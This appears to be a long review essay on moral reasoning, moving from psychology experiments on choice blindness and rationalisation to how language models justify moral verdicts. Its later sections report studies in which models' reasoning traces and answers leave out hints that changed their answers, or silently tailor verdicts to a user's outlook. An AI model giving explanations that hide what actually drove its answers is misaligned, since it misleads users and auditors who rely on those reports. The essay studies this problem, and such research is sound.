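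Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page on the clipboard. When participants turned that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that e-mail surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

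People corrected about half of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the question. But 69 per cent accepted at least one. The accepted reversals had moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so these answers were not lukewarm. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

Three raters who did not know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations. They all agreed that 53 per cent of participants had clearly argued, in at least one case, for the opposite of what they had marked. On this evidence, a fluent and apparently sincere argument for a moral view does not show that the speaker held that view shortly before.

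Hall and colleagues see a difficulty here for Haidt too, although he might welcome this as a case of reasons made up afterwards. If people had strong gut feelings about surveillance or prostitution, the reversed answer should have felt wrong. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* reports a test of this idea in which people saw a reversed verdict either while rereading the description of an act or only afterwards. Those who saw it afterwards should have rejected it more often, because their own intuition had time to return, but the two groups did not differ.

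Researchers elsewhere have found the basic effect, though its size varies. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tested 56 people face to face in Buenos Aires before a presidential election, and participants detected 40 per cent of the reversals. In an online version with more than 3,000 people, participants corrected 45 per cent of the altered answers. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that people corrected 12 per cent in an experiment with a magic trick and 41 per cent in another without one. People may be more willing to suspect an ordinary error than to suspect that the answers on their sheet have changed.

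The Argentine results also suggest that the reversals were superficial. The researchers told participants that their answers placed them nearer the candidate they opposed, and none of the 56 changed how they meant to vote. In the online survey, people were less confident in altered answers even when they did not correct them. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people unconsciously detected the changes. But the survey moved every altered answer close to the midpoint of the scale, and people might feel less confident about a mild opinion.

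People may also notice a switch and keep quiet about it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 64 people choose between pairs of photographs, and sometimes showed them the rejected picture as their choice. Participants let about 40 per cent of the switches pass without comment, but when later asked to pick out the switched pairs, they correctly identified about 65 per cent of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils also widened at the switched pictures, as pupils do when people are surprised, whether or not they spoke up. Of ten people who never complained, nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for them anyway.

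Confabulation has to be sincere, and those eight people knew they were defending a choice they had not made, so they were not confabulating. If many of Hall's participants did the same, his study is evidence of politeness more than of poor self-knowledge. But he gave them several chances to admit to suspicions. Even after seeing how the trick worked, they claimed to have noticed only about one reversal in ten on abstract principles, and almost none on current issues. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with magic tricks. The rate of silent detection also depended heavily on the material, at 83 per cent for colour photographs and 29 per cent for faces. Some of Hall's participants probably kept quiet, but it is hard to believe that most did.

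### Principles that follow verdicts

A person can also state a principle sincerely and apply it correctly, but have adopted it because it gave the verdict she wanted. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues tested for this in 2009 by varying who would die. They asked people whether it was permissible to sacrifice one man to save a larger number. When the man had a stereotypically White name, American liberals were more willing to accept the principle that saving more lives justifies the sacrifice than when he had a stereotypically Black name. More conservative participants showed no such difference, but in another of the studies they were more willing to excuse the unintended killing of civilians when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American.

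Hardly anyone would give the victim's name as a reason. The principle people gave can't fully explain their verdicts, because it applies equally to both men. But when liberals judged both versions in turn, they stuck to their first verdict. They may have believed that their principle was general and felt bound by it, or they may have noticed the names and wanted to look fair. Either way, the principle they had stated for a poor reason seems to have constrained their next verdict.

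In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the order of the trolley cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, even though philosophers spend years separating principles from reactions to cases. They were also able to state the doctrine, which Cushman's website visitors usually failed to do.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again reported order effects in professional philosophers. The effects were no smaller among those who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, and making people pause to consider other versions of the case did not reduce them. Still, order shifts ratings only modestly, so a philosopher's verdict must depend mostly on other things, and her stated principle could accurately describe many of them.

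### People who report their reasons well

All of these experiments look for influences that people would not expect or would not approve of. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead asked how well people know the weight they give to things they are openly considering. In some of their studies, people made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and in another study people chose between films.

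The simplest model of such a choice gives each home a value by multiplying every feature (a) by the weight (w) the person puts on it and adding up the results:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20, and every other feature 0. If one home scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen, and another scores 0 for size and 1 for its kitchen, the first has a value of 0.75 and the second 0.20, so she should take the larger home. The researchers estimated each participant's weights from their 100 choices, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding on one feature alone. They then compared these estimates with the weights the participant reported using.

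The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The 147 specialists in decision-making who predicted the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when these people were excluded. People knew less about their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported their whole method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

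Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed all of one person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for working out the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were not paid for accuracy, but they still reported the weights more accurately. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' did, and for films, five times as much. So they were not just guessing what anyone would want in a home, though some may have relied on what they knew of their own tastes instead of observing themselves decide.

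Earlier research found less self-knowledge, but still some. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that weights measured in different ways, such as by self-report and from choices, usually correlate at between 0.40 and 0.70. Morris and colleagues think some older studies underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone adds up all the features, which only 40 per cent of their own participants did.

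These results can be reconciled with Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues' participants chose a home from a table of nine features, so they had every candidate reason in front of them, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who compared stockings, were not prompted to consider position. If Morris and colleagues had secretly biased choices towards the home on the right, their participants might have accurately reported the weight they gave to kitchens and still missed the effect of position.

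People may find it harder to report the reasons for their moral verdicts than their reasons for choosing a home. Most people don't mind admitting that they care more about a home's size than its kitchen, but few will admit, even to themselves, that a victim's race affected their verdict. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility for social choices in general. Accuracy also varied greatly between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about self-understanding did not predict it, so people's confidence that they know their own reasons is poor evidence that they do.

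### How much a sincere reason is worth as evidence

A person's sincere reason for a moral verdict is moderately good evidence that the reason played a part, provided that it refers to something plainly visible in the case and that she had it in mind as she judged. The evidence is stronger if she gives the reason soon afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was in front of them and substitute whatever usually explains such a verdict. Someone who condemns Evan more than Jeff and gives as her reason that Evan acted is probably right about what made the difference, though she may have worked it out only when asked.

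A person's stated reason is much better evidence that the reason influenced her than that nothing else did. People are poor at detecting the influence of position, order or the presence of others, and they have a motive to overlook the influence of race or nationality. A juror who says she convicted because of the fingerprints may be telling the truth about their influence, but given the same fingerprints, she might have acquitted a defendant who looked more like her.

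An explanation should get little credit for sounding reasonable, because an outsider can often supply the same one, and Hall's participants argued well for views they had rejected minutes before. Checking the stated reason against the person's other verdicts is more informative. If a man says that he judges acts only by the harm they do, researchers can give him a hundred pairs of acts that vary in harm, consent and disgustingness, and estimate how much weight he gives each factor, as Morris and colleagues did for homes. If disgust has a large weight, his explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if he gave it sincerely. If harm has nearly all the weight, his explanation fits his verdicts, but he could still have learned this by noticing what he tends to condemn. The researchers would therefore also need to test whether an observer given the same hundred verdicts could describe his weights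 equally well.

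## How the definitions apply to language models

Researchers can have a language model judge a hundred pairs of acts in minutes, ask for a reason each time, then start a fresh conversation and repeat the test. This is harder to do with human participants. But psychologists wrote their definitions of moral reasoning to describe people, and both Haidt's definition and Paxton and Greene's contain the word "conscious".

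A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose Nadia asks one whether she may read her fifteen-year-old son's messages. He has stopped eating, and she suspects someone is bullying him.

### Three kinds of text

If Nadia tells the model to answer only yes or no, she gets a verdict with no stated reasons. The model processes her question and gives each possible next token a probability. If "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.4, and the program picks between them at random with those probabilities, she will get a yes in about 60 of 100 attempts.

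The model may instead write a reasoning trace first, which is text presented as its working. The trace might mention that the boy could be in danger, and that he would feel betrayed if he found out. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the probability of a whole text (y₁ to y_T) in response to a prompt (x) is a product:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

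When a language model writes its reasoning before its verdict, the verdict can depend on that reasoning. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) compared prompts that asked only for a verdict with prompts that asked for reasoning and then a verdict. Across 12 models and four sets of moral questions, every family of models was more accurate on average when it wrote reasoning first. Writing text first therefore improved accuracy, but the comparison does not show that the considerations in the text caused the improvement.

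The third kind is an explanation requested afterwards. Nadia gets "Yes" and asks why. The input now includes her question, the "Yes" and her request for reasons, and the model produces text that is likely to follow them. If asked why after one of the 40 attempts that gave "No", it would most likely defend "No". If somebody changed that "No" to "Yes" in the record before asking, the model might well defend "Yes", as many people in Hall's study in a Swedish park defended survey answers they had not given.

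An explanation that depends on the answer can still be true, because the model still has Nadia's question and can use the same internal results that led to the verdict. But it usually cannot use the trace. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that a trace is typically missing from the conversation the model can see later, so they had to paste each trace back in before asking the model to defend it. People often cannot see the trace either. For the models in that study, OpenAI supplied only an encrypted trace, and Anthropic and Google supplied summaries.

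### A substitute for "conscious"

Under a literal reading of "conscious," a model without consciousness meets neither definition, however good its arguments are. This reading is consistent, but it makes every question about a model's moral reasoning depend on whether the model is conscious, which nobody can settle by studying its arguments.

The alternative is to ask what purpose the word "conscious" serves in the definitions. Haidt uses it to separate effortful, controllable thinking from automatic processes. A functional substitute could keep the requirement of control and drop the requirement of awareness. It would require a process with several steps, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, a new fact or instruction can redirect the steps, and the steps can change the outcome. Neither Haidt nor Paxton and Greene proposed this substitute, and anyone who thinks awareness is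 essential to reasoning will reject it.

If "outcome" means only the verdict, the substitute excludes Haidt's central case, in which Anna looks for support after she has condemned Robert. The outcome must also include the argument if the definition is to stay as broad as Haidt made it. A model that tries a reason, finds that it does not fit the facts and replaces it would then be reasoning, even if its verdict never changed.

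Paxton and Greene also require that a moral judgment be checked for consistency with other moral judgments. Suppose the model had written earlier in the conversation that a husband should not read his wife's diary, even if he is worried about her. Its trace on Nadia's question then compares the two cases and includes a difference between them, that the wife is an adult whereas the boy is a child who may be in danger. This is consistency reasoning, at least in form. A trace that only listed the risks of looking and of not looking would satisfy Haidt's definition but not Paxton and Greene's.

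It is unclear what a model's moral commitments are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, with no stable standpoint of their own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises the related worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments. One could say that a model is committed to a principle if its verdicts follow that principle across many cases and wordings. One could also treat whatever it has said in the current conversation as a commitment, but that commitment would end with the conversation.

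Bucciarelli and colleagues count unconscious inference as reasoning, so their definition can be applied to language models without a substitute for consciousness. A verdict given without explanation can count as the product of reasoning, but only if the model derived it from premises rather than reproducing a familiar answer to a familiar dilemma.

Saunders's phrase "consciously and deliberately" would need the substitute, but his list of abilities applies easily to models. No single answer to Nadia could show that a model has all of these abilities. He also notes that vision can fail in separate ways: some people have trouble seeing edges, others letters. A model's capacity could be just as uneven.

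| Definition | What a model has to do | Bare verdict | Trace before the verdict | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucciarelli and colleagues | Derive or evaluate implications from premises | Yes, if an inference produced it | Yes, if it draws inferences | Yes, if it draws inferences |
| Haidt, with the substitute | Take controlled steps that can change the verdict or the argument | No | Yes, if later steps use earlier ones | Yes, if later steps use earlier ones |
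| Paxton and Greene, with the substitute | Compare a verdict with other moral commitments | No | Only if it makes the comparison | Only if it makes the comparison |
| Saunders, with the substitute | Perform a range of moral tasks | Not enough alone | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |

### Where the comparison with intuition breaks down

Whether people can see a language model's steps is a poor guide to whether it took any. A bare verdict shows no steps, while a trace takes longer and people can follow it, but these differences are not enough to call the verdict the model's intuition and the trace its reasoning.

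A model passes its input through many layers of calculation, each working on the results of the one before, so a single pass has room for several steps. *MoReBench* (2025), a study of moral reasoning described below, found that the largest model in a family often had a lower-scoring trace than a smaller one, and suggests that larger models may do implicitly, within a single pass, what smaller ones have to write out. This is a conjecture, since the researchers did not look inside the models. If it is right, some bare verdicts are reasoning in Bucciarelli's sense. They would still fail the functional substitute, because a pass runs through the layers in a fixed order and cannot return to an earlier layer in light of what a later one has computed.

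A trace r is idle when the probability of the verdict v given the prompt x and the trace, P(v | x, r), is about the same for every trace the model is likely to write. For example, the model might have a 60 per cent chance of answering yes to Nadia whether its trace discusses her son's safety or his privacy. The steps would come before the verdict and look like reasons for it, but would not affect it.

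In some traces, the model also settles on a verdict almost immediately. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) calls this early commitment, and defines it as taking a side in the first third of the analysis, before adequately examining the other side. An opening summary of the story does not count as analysis. What the model writes in the trace after an early commitment is justification after the fact, even though it comes before the final answer. It can still affect that answer, because the model may reverse itself later in the trace.

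Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, give an example of a one-sided trace. They had a small model choose relevant considerations from a list of 37 and then reason from its choices. In the example, off-duty firefighters cut down trees, and their chief thought they could all take some of the wood. The state ethics commission reprimanded him, and he blamed a miscommunication. The model had to say whether punishing him was acceptable to someone who values ethical public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes. It selected ten considerations but mentioned only two in its trace, both in favour of upholding standards, and answered yes. The correct answer, given those values, was that the case is ambiguous.

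Lee and colleagues tried to make models use more of the considerations they select by training them on traces that had ended in the correct verdict. The models' scores on the main test rose by an average of 3.71 points. But with three possible answers, a model that guessed would be right about a third of the time, so this method must also keep some traces in which the considerations did not affect the verdict.

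### Verdicts, justifications and what governed them

Evaluators can separately assess whether a model's moral verdicts are good, whether its justifications are good, and whether those justifications determined the verdicts. Which matters most depends on what people use the model for.

Someone who wants advice can weigh the reasons herself, so the quality of the justification matters most. If the model warns Nadia that her son may stop confiding in her, the warning is useful whether or not it affected the model's verdict. The verdict matters too, because a worried parent may simply follow it. How the model reached the verdict matters if Nadia would object to the real cause, such as a tendency to approve of whatever the user seems to want.

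When people delegate decisions to a model, it may act before anyone reads its reasons, so good verdicts matter most. A good justification still matters to the people affected, who may want to contest the decision. An auditor who asks why one patient got a kidney before another needs to know what determined the choice, and even an excellent argument would mislead her if it played no part in that choice. She may do better to ignore the explanation and test whether changing one patient's age in the record changes the ranking.

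Predicting a model's verdicts in new cases also requires knowing what governs them. Suppose a hospital has a model rank pairs of transplant patients. The model always puts the younger patient first but explains each ranking by medical urgency. In 95 of the hospital's 100 pairs, the younger patient is also the more urgent case, so the model gets 95 rankings right and gives a good reason for them. At a second hospital, the younger patient is the more urgent case in only 50 of 100 pairs, so the model gets half of them wrong. Nobody could have predicted this from the model's verdicts and explanations at the first hospital without examining the five exceptions.

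One objection is that none of this matters if people can check the argument on its merits, as chemists could with the structure of benzene. If a model argues that Nadia should talk to her son before she reads anything, she can examine the premises and decide whether they support the conclusion. The objection is strong when the argument is short and the reader has the time and knowledge to test it.

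Schwitzgebel and Ellis's reply that moral arguments are harder to check also applies to models. Readers have the further problem that they see only what the model has written. The trace about the fire chief is misleading because it leaves out forgiveness, and someone who checked each sentence for errors could miss the omission. The fact that readers find an argument convincing isn't reassuring either. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading models were more persuasive than human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win.

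Most importantly, checking an argument helps justify only the verdict it supports. Reviewers at the first hospital could have approved 95 sound arguments about urgency without learning anything about the role of age. Correcting a faulty argument would not have changed the next ranking, because the arguments were not producing the rankings. The process that produces the verdicts matters whenever people rely on verdicts they have not checked individually, and people usually delegate decisions so that they don't have to check each one.

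### What the benchmarks score

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, for example from experts or paid volunteers. Only 33 asked for justifications. In their assessment, just one paper required models to pick out what was morally relevant from raw information. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues make the same criticism of prepackaged scenarios in *Discerning What Matters*, since a story written by an ethicist already points to the features that matter.

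*MoReBench* scores a language model's reasoning procedure. Some of its 1,000 scenarios are everyday requests for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to decide how to act, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted them from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviewed them. Another language model judges which criteria the tested model's reasoning trace meets.

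The researchers checked that the criteria did not favour one conclusion. Experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The benchmark therefore assesses justifications largely independently of verdicts. The table shows results for the traces of 14 models from 2025.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
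|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Explaining how considerations bear on one another | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Helping someone deal with the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

(The paper's prose gives lower averages for most of these, such as 41.5 per cent for how considerations bear on one another, but the scores of the individual models support the figures above.)

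Models scored highest on avoiding harm, which a trace can partly achieve by leaving things out, and lowest on integrating considerations. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on the tutor could weaken students' independent thinking and hurt them in the next tournament. Skill in mathematics or programming did not predict a model's score, but longer traces scored higher. After the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five model families they compared.

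These criteria come closer to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's idea of responsible thinking than to Paxton and Greene's definition. An expert who writes criteria for one scenario cannot check whether the model's verdict fits what it says about other scenarios. The benchmark also does not test whether a trace determined the answer. Models with better traces tended to give better final responses once the researchers corrected for length (a correlation of 0.47, not statistically significant), but a model could write both well without either affecting the other.

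In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute the low scores more to the test than to the models. The experts had listed criteria, whereas the models had written open-ended answers, which nobody would expect to mention everything relevant. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write criteria too, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' criteria. They also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting these raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

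The like-for-like comparison is persuasive evidence that models know which considerations matter. The higher scores are harder to interpret, because under the rewritten criteria a very small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0, only slightly less than the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 90.2. Either this kind of moral analysis is easy for models, or the new criteria are too general to distinguish good analysis from adequate analysis. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not show whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

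Henselmans and colleagues test whether a justification holds up under questioning. Their method identifies the type of argument a model has used, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy, and asks the model the standard critical questions for that type. Other models then score whether the replies are believable, relevant and sufficient. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both score well. Questioning tests an argument better than a single reading does, but a skilled advocate can also defend a conclusion reached on other grounds. When a model defends a trace that the researchers have pasted in, it may be treating the trace just as it would a stranger's argument.

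### The Google DeepMind proposal

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, including the philosopher Joshua May, published a proposal in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

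Their main difficulty is what they call the facsimile problem. A model is trained on enormous amounts of text, including standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may reproduce a pattern from that text without any reasoning about the case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes a possible example. The 13 models tested overwhelmingly used the language of Kohlberg's two highest stages, and some gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. The paper infers that this is "moral ventriloquism" but does not claim to have proved it.

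Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which use cases that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data and are designed so that the model can't pass by guessing the expected answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. This case presumably resembles incest closely enough that a model relying on familiar patterns would condemn it as incest.

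Haas and colleagues want researchers to vary each case systematically. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is added, but not when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday or the researcher rewords the question. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Haas and colleagues add that moral norms differ between cultures and fields of life, and they do not think a clever test can solve this problem. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

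These tests show what a verdict depends on without relying on the model's own explanation, much as Cushman, Young and Hauser's paired stories did for people. They would expose the model that ranks transplant patients by age. But they do not check whether the model's justification cites the considerations that govern its verdict. A model could correctly rank patients by urgency in every case but explain each ranking by the patient's chance of recovery. It would pass the tests for competence, but its explanations would mislead an auditor who relied on them to learn how it chose.

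## What experiments show about models' moral justifications

Faithfulness is the degree to which a justification describes what determined the answer. Researchers measure it in models much as psychologists do in people, by changing something in the case and checking whether the explanation mentions the change.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test, researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a note that an expert favours a particular wrong answer. They count only the questions where this hint makes the model switch to the expert's answer, and check how often its reasoning trace mentions the expert. If the model switches on 80 of 200 questions and its trace mentions the expert in 20 of those 80, it has acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint mattered.

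Some of the 80 switches may be due to chance, since models often answer differently when asked the same question twice. If 10 would have happened anyway, and none of those 10 traces mentions the expert, the true rate is 20/70, or 29 per cent. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful traces, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also counts only questions that the model got right before it saw the hint.

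The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to write long reasoning traces. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

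Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The share of hints acknowledged, among those that had influenced a model's answers, ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, but Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledgement was looser, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Two ways of judging the same transcripts gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent, and rates of 68 and 99 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. These rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used and how acknowledgement was judged.

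How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79 per cent of the influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54 per cent of those that cited a Stanford professor, and about 36 per cent of those that said the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Deference to others and pressure to agree with one's earlier answers are common in moral conversations, so the overall rates may overstate how candid models would be as moral advisers.

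These were exam questions with right answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, instead used questions about values, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They told 15 open-weight models something about the user's outlook, for example that the user was a utilitarian or a deontologist. Their standard was also stricter, since a model had to state in its trace that it was tailoring its answer to the user's outlook, not just mention that outlook.

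If F is the share of answers that match the user's outlook, and V is the share of those answers whose traces record the tailoring, then F(1 − V) is the share of all answers that match with no record of the tailoring in the trace. With F at 0.5 and V at 0.4, for example, that share is 30 per cent. All 15 models recorded the tailoring less often when the information came from a software tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when it was in the user's own message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

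But some of the silent matches are probably coincidences. Each scenario appeared with both of two opposing outlooks, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match half the time. The match rate was between 43 and 58 per cent, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm position when given no information about the user, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If an outlook buried in someone's email simply influenced models less, more of the matches would be accidental, and the traces for those matches would be accurate in not mentioning any tailoring.

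Outsiders depend largely on what the leading companies publish about their own models. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) checked disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. By their account, Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, suggests that the model's reasoning traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios.

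*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that help explain why the rates vary so much. Traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to reach the answer, but a model can go on writing long after its answer is fixed. Few moral dilemmas require a trace as a long calculation does, since a model can usually answer yes or no without one. Moral traces may therefore be less faithful than mathematical ones, though none of these studies compares the two.

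### Reasons before the verdict and reasons after it

Users often read only the final answer, which can leave out influences that appear in the trace. Using a rough keyword count on cases where the hint had changed the answer, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. These omissions mislead the reader about what influenced the answer, whatever their cause. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a final answer is also shorter and addressed to a reader who asked a question, and people leave things out too when they write for someone else.

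In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared two conditions, using the same reader for both. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and only one of two groups can be saved. The groups differed in size, age, gender, fitness or social status. In one condition, the models reasoned step by step and then chose. In the other, they chose and then gave their reasons in the same reply.

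Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving those who will contribute most in future. The other eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share. The difference averaged 0.052 for reasons given before the choice and 0.230 for reasons given after it. The consequentialist share therefore rose from 52.6 to 61.5 per cent. The earlier reasons were almost evenly split, so the abstract's description of them as favouring deontology is accurate only in comparison with the later ones.

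Samway and colleagues suspect that models which choose first rely on associations from training and then build a consequentialist case for their choice. That would be rationalisation, but the justifications could also have changed simply because the models made different choices in the two conditions. On a scale from 0 (never saving the larger group) to 1 (always saving it), they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals may well cite the doctor's future contribution, which counts as a consequentialist reason and may also be the true reason for the choice.

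To test for rationalisation, researchers could compare a model's reasons across the two conditions, using only the dilemmas in which it saved the same group in both. They could then replace the doctor with someone less useful to society and see whether the choice changed. If the model still saved that person, the doctor's future contribution probably did not determine the choice.

Samway and colleagues have some evidence that the reasons models give before a choice are more informative than those they give afterwards. Across models, the types of reason given beforehand better predicted how often a model saved the larger group. They accept that this correlation does not establish that the reasons had any effect on the choices.

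*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also found that models' verdicts change with the order in which they judge and explain, but its results give reason to doubt that reasoning causes the change. The study used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On a sample of 100 of these, four models changed 22.8 per cent of their verdicts when they had to explain before judging. They changed almost as many, 22.5 per cent, when the researchers only moved the same instructions to another part of the prompt, which gave the models no extra chance to reason.

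The two changes affected the verdicts differently, though. In a larger sample, models that explained first blamed everyone or no one in 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent when they judged first. Moving the instructions instead produced more verdicts that blamed only one side. Writing the explanation first may therefore have made models slightly more likely to consider both sides, but most of the changed verdicts could be due to ordinary sensitivity to the prompt's format.

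### What the labels measure

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* used Kohlberg's six stages of moral development to score more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the story of Heinz and the drug. It placed 86 per cent of the responses in the top two stages, with 55 per cent at stage 5 and 31 per cent at stage 6. It puts the usual figure for people in those two stages at about 20 per cent, with about half at stage 4. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. The paper proposes that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

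The scores cannot show this, because they measure only how well a model can justify a verdict. Someone who had memorised a textbook on Kohlberg would score as well as someone who had thought hard about justice for years. Models also had no childhood in which to work their way up from stage 1, but this matters little because neither Haidt's definition of moral reasoning nor Paxton and Greene's requires one.

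The scoring is also open to doubt. Language models scored the responses, and no people checked the scores. The researchers acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what companies train models to write, so the judges may be rewarding familiar language. The judges put almost a third of the responses at stage 6, which Kohlberg himself had stopped scoring. The published figures are also inconsistent. The overall table puts 10 per cent of responses at stage 4, but a breakdown by model shows such responses from only two models, at about 11 per cent each, which would be less than 2 per cent of the total. The main finding, that models mostly write in the language of the top stages, would hold with either figure.

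The researchers' more interesting claim is that some models make choices that do not fit the reasons they give. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B most often gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers associate with lower stages. This would be good evidence of unfaithfulness if a model had argued that life matters more than property and then concluded that Heinz should not steal the drug.

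But the researchers' charts show breaking a rule as the principled choice, although someone can argue at stage 5 that Heinz should obey the law. The choices also depended heavily on the dilemma. Nearly all the responses favored breaking the rule in the trolley case and following it in a case about whether a doctor should tell the truth. Some of the apparent mismatches may therefore come from how the choices were coded. To find out, researchers would have to check whether each argument supports its conclusion.

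Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, labelled individual steps instead of whole responses. They had three models respond to each of 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, examine intentions and context, consider several perspectives, and reach a judgement. Another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed from one step to the next in 55 to 58 per cent of cases, and only about one response in six kept the same leading theory throughout.

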